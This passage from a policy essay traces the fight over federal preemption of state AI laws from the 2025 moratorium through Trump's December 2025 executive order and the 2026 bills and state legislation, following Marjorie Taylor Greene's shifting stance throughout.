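Vice President JD Vance's remarks are more informative, because Greene said she had lobbied the White House. Vance said in June that he could "go both ways" on the clause and did not expect it to survive. He did not want California to control AI, but he agreed with Tennessee's senators, Blackburn and Bill Hagerty, about protecting country musicians. His doubts sound like Blackburn's rather than Greene's. Greene probably made the clause more controversial among Republicans and gave the leadership another reason to drop it, but the Senate would probably have removed it without her.

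### The July orders and the funding threat

Three weeks after the vote, the Trump administration took up funding conditions again. On 23 July it published *America's AI Action Plan*, and Trump signed three executive orders on AI. Press reports disagree about which document contained the threat to states' funding. Baio's *MTG again lashes out at Trump this time over his AI plan* attributes it to the orders, as Greene did. StateScoop's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* correctly places it in the plan. The orders dealt with permits for data centres, exports of American AI and political bias in the AI that federal agencies buy, and none of them made federal money depend on a state's AI laws.

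The plan recommended that agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding discretionary AI-related funding, and limit awards where those rules might make the funding less effective. It also said the federal government should not interfere with prudent state laws that do not unduly restrict innovation. This was a weaker threat than Cruz's clause, which would have written the condition into law, named the programme and fixed a ten-year term. An action plan cannot create new legal powers, so agencies could apply its advice only where Congress had already given them enough discretion over a grant. They would also have had to decide which state laws were too burdensome. StateScoop reported in November that the threat had not yet materialised.

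Greene responded on X on 24 July that withholding money from states that regulate AI was "an absolute threat to federalism" and the reason she had opposed the moratorium. The policy existed, though she attributed it to the wrong document. A state that depends on federal grants might drop a law before any agency acted against it.

Most of her post was about other dangers. She objected to "rapid AI expansion with little to no guardrails" and to data centres that use "literally millions of gallons per day" of water for cooling. The largest data centres can use that much, though many use far less, depending on their size and cooling method. AlterNet's *Marjorie Taylor Greene publicly breaks with Trump over key policy issue* quotes her prediction that counties would compete for data centres to bring in tax revenue, and that lawsuits would follow when the buildings took water from their neighbours.

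Greene warned that a data centre could take water from "surrounding counties and states". Her concern is reasonable, but it is weak support for state control, because a state that gains the tax revenue has little reason to protect the state downstream. This is a common argument for federal rules. The plan's threat also did not clearly cover water permits, which regulate buildings and rivers, not AI systems.

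She also returned to the argument that the United States must deregulate AI to keep up with China. "Competing with China does not mean become like China", she wrote, by threatening states' rights, replacing human jobs on a mass scale and damaging the water supply. In June she had expected states to attract AI companies with light regulation, but now she complained that the federal government had too few safeguards. Her objection had first been about who should regulate AI, but it now extended to how fast the country should build it, where she disagreed with Trump's AI policy as a whole.

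## The defence bill, the December 2025 order and the dispute since

Supporters of the moratorium kept pushing for it after the Senate vote. In September 2025, Cruz said the idea was "not at all dead" (Butler, 2025, *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*). Alan Butler runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group that opposes preemption. Two months later, House leaders tried to put a similar ban into the National Defense Authorization Act ("the defence bill"), the annual military policy law that Congress treats as must-pass.

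### Scalise's plan

Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, disclosed the plan to Punchbowl News on Monday 17 November. Trump endorsed it on social media the next evening. He called for "one Federal Standard" to replace 50 state regimes, warned that China would otherwise catch up, and told Congress to "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill". But StateScoop reported on 19 November that the leaders had published no text. Nobody outside the negotiations could tell how long the ban would last, which laws it would spare, or whether it would include a federal standard.

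The Byrd Rule, which had been a problem for the moratorium earlier, applies only to budget bills and so did not affect the defence bill. But the defence bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so at least seven Democrats would have had to let through a clause much like the one their whole caucus had opposed in July. Scalise could hope that they would not block a military bill over the clause. In a letter of 20 November published by Senator Markey's office (2025), Ed Markey urged Senate Democrats to commit to opposing the entire defence bill over it.

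Opposition outside Congress was as broad as it had been in the summer. More than 280 state lawmakers and 36 state attorneys general, from both parties, asked Congress to reject a ban, according to The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations*. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, told StateScoop that nobody could argue the ban had anything to do with defence. Butler wrote that the members of both parties drafting the bill did not support the plan either.

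Scalise conceded to reporters on 2 December that the defence bill "wasn't the best place" for the preemption clause, but said leaders were "still looking at other places", according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). The final bill did not include the clause.

### Greene's post and her allies' reasons

In June, Greene had complained that she received the moratorium's text too late. This time she objected without waiting for a text, writing on X, "There should not be a moratorium on states rights for AI." She added that states must keep the right to make laws on AI "and anything else for the benefit of their state", and that "Federalism must be preserved."

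News outlets disagree about what Greene's post was answering. The Washington Stand's *AI Regulation Moratorium Fails to Pass Senate NDAA* (2025) treats it as part of the fight over the defence bill. MEAWW's *Trump to sign 'One Rule' executive order on AI* (2025) presents it as a reaction to the order that Trump announced on 8 December, but dates it to November, before the announcement. A draft of the order was circulating by 19 November, and Greene may have had it in mind too. But Congress usually called the ban a "moratorium", so she was probably answering Scalise, which would date the post to 17 November or later.

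NewsNation's *Trump signs order to fight state AI laws* (2025) names Greene, Josh Hawley and Florida governor Ron DeSantis among the Republicans who resisted the clause. Greene's resistance seems to have been little more than the post. Press accounts of the dispute mention no amendment or letter from her, and no threat to vote against the defence bill like the one she had made in June.

Her allies had more specific reasons. Hawley said the clause would stop states from banning deepfake pornography and protecting children online, and he blamed the clause on lobbying by technology companies. He was guessing at the effects of a text he had probably not seen, and the House's version in May had exempted criminal laws. He also defended federalism, mainly because he liked what Republican states had done with it, though he admitted that some states probably had "crazy" rules.

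DeSantis wanted Florida to pass its own AI law. His proposal would have given parents control over their children's use of companion chatbots, and he argued that states had to act because the federal government was not. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, who had state AI laws to defend, also opposed the clause.

Steve Bannon, the podcaster and former White House strategist, worried most about who influenced Trump. In a statement quoted in AlterNet's *MAGA slams Trump for 'humiliating' and 'entirely unenforceable' assault on states’ rights*, he accused "tech bros" of turning Trump's supporters against him "while they line their pockets". A good federal law on children's safety might have satisfied Hawley or DeSantis, and Bannon might have accepted one the industry disliked. Greene's argument made compromise harder, because she claimed the same right for states on every subject.

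### The break with Trump

Trump broke with Greene before Scalise disclosed his plan. He withdrew his endorsement of her on 14 November and called her a "traitor" the next day, according to Michigan Public's *Marjorie Taylor Greene says Trump policies are 'not America first'* (2025). Neither politician blamed AI for the break. Fredly (2025), in *Marjorie Taylor Greene says she’s resigning from Congress*, reports that Greene attributed it to her campaign to release the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Trump said it began when he sent her a poll showing that she had no chance of becoming a senator or governor.

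On 21 November, Greene announced that she would leave Congress on 5 January 2026. In her resignation video, transcribed in Rev's *MTG Resigning*, she listed "AI state moratoriums" among the few areas in which she had disagreed with Trump, alongside visas for skilled foreign workers, 50-year mortgages, foreign wars and the Epstein files. Her formal letters of 8 December, printed in the Congressional Record's *Resignation from the House of Representatives* (2026), contain only the date of her departure and a sentence of thanks.

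After her break with Trump, Greene lost most of the influence she had in June, when she could lobby the White House as an ally. Trump now boasted that he did not return her calls. Her vote also mattered less, because a defence bill that needed Democratic votes in the Senate was unlikely to depend on one House Republican. Her vote would have mattered again only if House Democrats had united against the bill over preemption.

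Her departure may have helped supporters of a ban. Kyabram Free Press' *Former Trump loyalist Greene to resign from Congress* put the Republican majority without her at 218 to 213. If every member voted and all Democrats opposed a ban, Republican leaders could then lose two of their own members and still win. If Greene had stayed and voted no, they could have lost only one other.

### What the December order does

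Trump had been considering an executive order since November, but House leaders asked him to wait while they tried the defence bill, NewsNation reported. Once that attempt had failed, he announced on 8 December that there "must be only One Rulebook" for AI. He signed "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence" ("the December order") three days later. Arroyo (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, goes through its sections, which give these instructions:

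- The attorney general must set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It can argue that a law conflicts with existing federal rules, unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or is unlawful in some other way.
- The Commerce Department must review state AI laws and identify those that burden innovation. It must flag any that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" or that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.
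- The department must also make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of the money in BEAD, the broadband programme that Cruz had used. Other agencies must look for grants that they could deny to states that pass or enforce such laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must address state laws on truthful outputs under its ban on deceptive practices.
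- Trump's advisers must recommend a law to Congress that would preempt state AI laws.

The order put less broadband money at risk than Cruz's clause had. Butler quotes the order as covering only "non-deployment funds", roughly what a state has left after paying for its networks, whereas Cruz's clause also covered construction money. But the order's instruction on other grants went further than Cruz's clause, because it applied to every federal agency.

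The phrase "truthful outputs" was aimed partly at Colorado. The order cited the state's law against algorithmic discrimination and claimed that such laws lead AI models to give "false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. Butler replies that no state requires models to alter truthful outputs. Butler and the administration disagree about what counts as truthful. If a hiring program scores women lower because a company hired few women in the past, Colorado could argue that correcting the scores removes an error, while the administration could see the same change as distorting the data.

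Under the order, the advisers' recommendation to Congress may not propose preempting state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure or a state's own purchase and use of AI, and the advisers may exempt other topics. These exemptions apply only to the recommendation, and do not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or an agency from withholding a grant because of one. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, suggested at the signing that the administration would leave children's safety laws alone, but the order does not include that commitment.

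### Why an order cannot preempt state law

An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, not a federal law, so it does not override state law by itself. An agency's rules can override state law, but only if Congress has given the agency that power. The December order therefore left every state AI law in force when Trump signed it, and its later effect depended on what courts and agencies could do under existing law.

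Butler thinks the federal agencies could do very little to override state AI laws. The FCC regulates communications providers, not AI developers, and he argues that the FTC's power over deceptive practices does not override those laws. He also doubts that the Commerce Department can add a condition to broadband money that Congress has already appropriated. Cruz had tried to write such a condition into law, which would have been unnecessary if the department could already impose it.

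He is less convincing on lawsuits. He thinks the federal government has no standing to challenge these state laws on its own, and could at most join cases that companies bring. But the federal government sued Arizona over the state's immigration measures and won most of the case. The task force's harder problem is finding a federal law that conflicts with the state ones, since Congress has passed so few on AI.

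The administration instead relied on the federal government's authority over interstate commerce, which Sacks suggested allowed it to override state AI laws. But that power belongs to Congress, which had twice declined to use it. Without a statute, the task force would have to persuade judges that a state law burdens interstate commerce so heavily that the Constitution forbids it. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, pointed out that states regulate interstate commerce "all the time". He cited *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's restrictions on the sale of pork even though the state buys most of its pork from other states. After that ruling, an AI developer would struggle to win merely by showing that a state's rules affect its business elsewhere.

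The order is easier to defend on narrower grounds. Sacks said it gave the administration "tools to push back" on the most excessive state laws. A president can ask Congress for a law and tell the attorney general to bring lawsuits. Those parts of the order are probably lawful, but they fall well short of the single rulebook that Trump had announced.

Greene does not appear to have commented on the signed order. MEAWW used her November post instead, and AlterNet quoted her as refusing to vote for "any bill" that "lets AI run wild for the next 10 years". That wording fits the budget bill rather than the order, which has no time limit. Three weeks before Trump signed the order, she complained in her resignation statement that his government had "mostly sidelined" the legislature, according to Missoula Current's *Marjorie Taylor Greene torches House GOP in resignation announcement*. That would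 be a fair criticism of the order, which pursued what Congress had refused to pass.

### Results in court and in the states

A year later, the order had produced no court ruling against a state AI law. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, went to court over Colorado's law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Colorado replaced the law on 14 May 2026, before any judge decided the case. The new version mainly requires companies to tell people when AI influences an important decision about them, such as whether to hire them or give them a loan.

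The lawsuits may have hastened that retreat, but Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had also been pressing for a weaker law. Levy (2026) mentioned Polis's pressure but no lawsuit in *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI*, an Associated Press report of 14 June, and wrote that the White House had given no sign of suing a state or withholding money. Broadband Breakfast's account of the lawsuit is probably right because it is later and more specific, but no report contradicts Levy about the money.

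The FTC did not act until July, when it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed statement that federal law implicitly preempts a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC responded that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. The statement was still a proposal at the end of November.

The administration had more success with Republican politicians than with judges. The Florida House refused to take up DeSantis's bill, and its Republican speaker, Daniel Perez, said Trump had made clear that AI regulation was a federal matter. In Utah, a bill on advanced AI stalled after the White House told legislators in a one-sentence memo that it was "categorically opposed". The order didn't need legal force in either case, because Republican legislators who wanted to stay on good terms with Trump had reason enough to drop a bill.

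Most states continued to legislate on AI, and Levy reported that legislators introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon passed laws on chatbots. Many of these were meant to protect children, and the administration had said it would not oppose laws of that kind. The Illinois legislature risked more opposition from the administration by voting almost unanimously to make developers of the most advanced models hire independent auditors, on top of safety rules like those in California and New York. When asked about Trump's threat, the bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said that Illinois was "pretty independent".

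### From a ban to a federal minimum

The White House sent Congress the recommended framework on 20 March 2026. It called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" but gave little detail. Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, preferred a federal standard to a patchwork of state laws, but said in Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026) that the framework was too vague on job losses and did too little to hold companies accountable.

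On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Democrat who had corrected Greene at the hearing a year earlier, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) explains that the draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. California's law on disclosing training data would have been among them. States could still have regulated how people use AI, so Colorado could have kept rules for employers that use it in hiring.

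Unlike the moratorium, the draft would have replaced state rules with federal ones. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, which the draft defined as death or injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage. They could have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day. State attorneys general could have enforced some of the new standards.

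The draft answered Greene's objection to Johnson that there was no federal bill to read, but not her broader claim that states should keep their powers whatever Congress offers in return. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft would turn the existing minimum into "a federal ceiling". A state that saw a new danger in how companies build AI would have had to wait up to three years or persuade Congress to act.

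Obernolte and Trahan then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in only three areas: risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November 2026, after Democrats won control of the next House, Trahan proposed giving states more room through "floor preemption", in which federal law sets a minimum and a state may enforce a stricter rule but not a weaker one. Courts might have trouble deciding which rule is stricter if, for example, a state requires more frequent audits but lets developers publish less about them.

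Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require federal approval before a company releases an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Like Trahan's revised bill, neither would override stronger state laws, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). None of the three had become law by 4 December.

Preemption could also come through laws on other subjects. In December 2025, a House committee took up 18 online safety bills, including a version of the Kids Online Safety Act, which Blackburn had wanted Congress to pass before any moratorium. Butler warned that some of the bills would block any state law that "relates to" their provisions. Most rules for technology companies relate in some way to children's safety or personal data, so courts could read that phrase to cover many AI laws that the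 bills never mention.

### Greene since leaving Congress

Greene has moved further from the Republican Party since January 2026. In June she said she no longer supported it (Lupiani, 2026, *Georgia's Marjorie Taylor Greene says she's done with Republican Party*). She does not appear to have taken a public position on the Obernolte-Trahan draft or the bills that followed it.

Her opposition to data centres has drawn more attention. On 17 July 2026, the day before a national protest, The New Republic's *And Now, MAGA—and MTG, Even!—Have Joined the Anti–Data Center Movement* counted her among the movement's new supporters. "New" is a little misleading, because she attacked data centres' use of water a year earlier in her post on Trump's AI plan.

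That same week, New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, halted data centre construction across the state for a year. Hochul was using the kind of state power Greene had defended, against an industry Greene also wanted to restrain. But the December order had exempted data centre infrastructure from its proposed federal preemption law, so a state could restrict data centres without settling who should regulate AI models.
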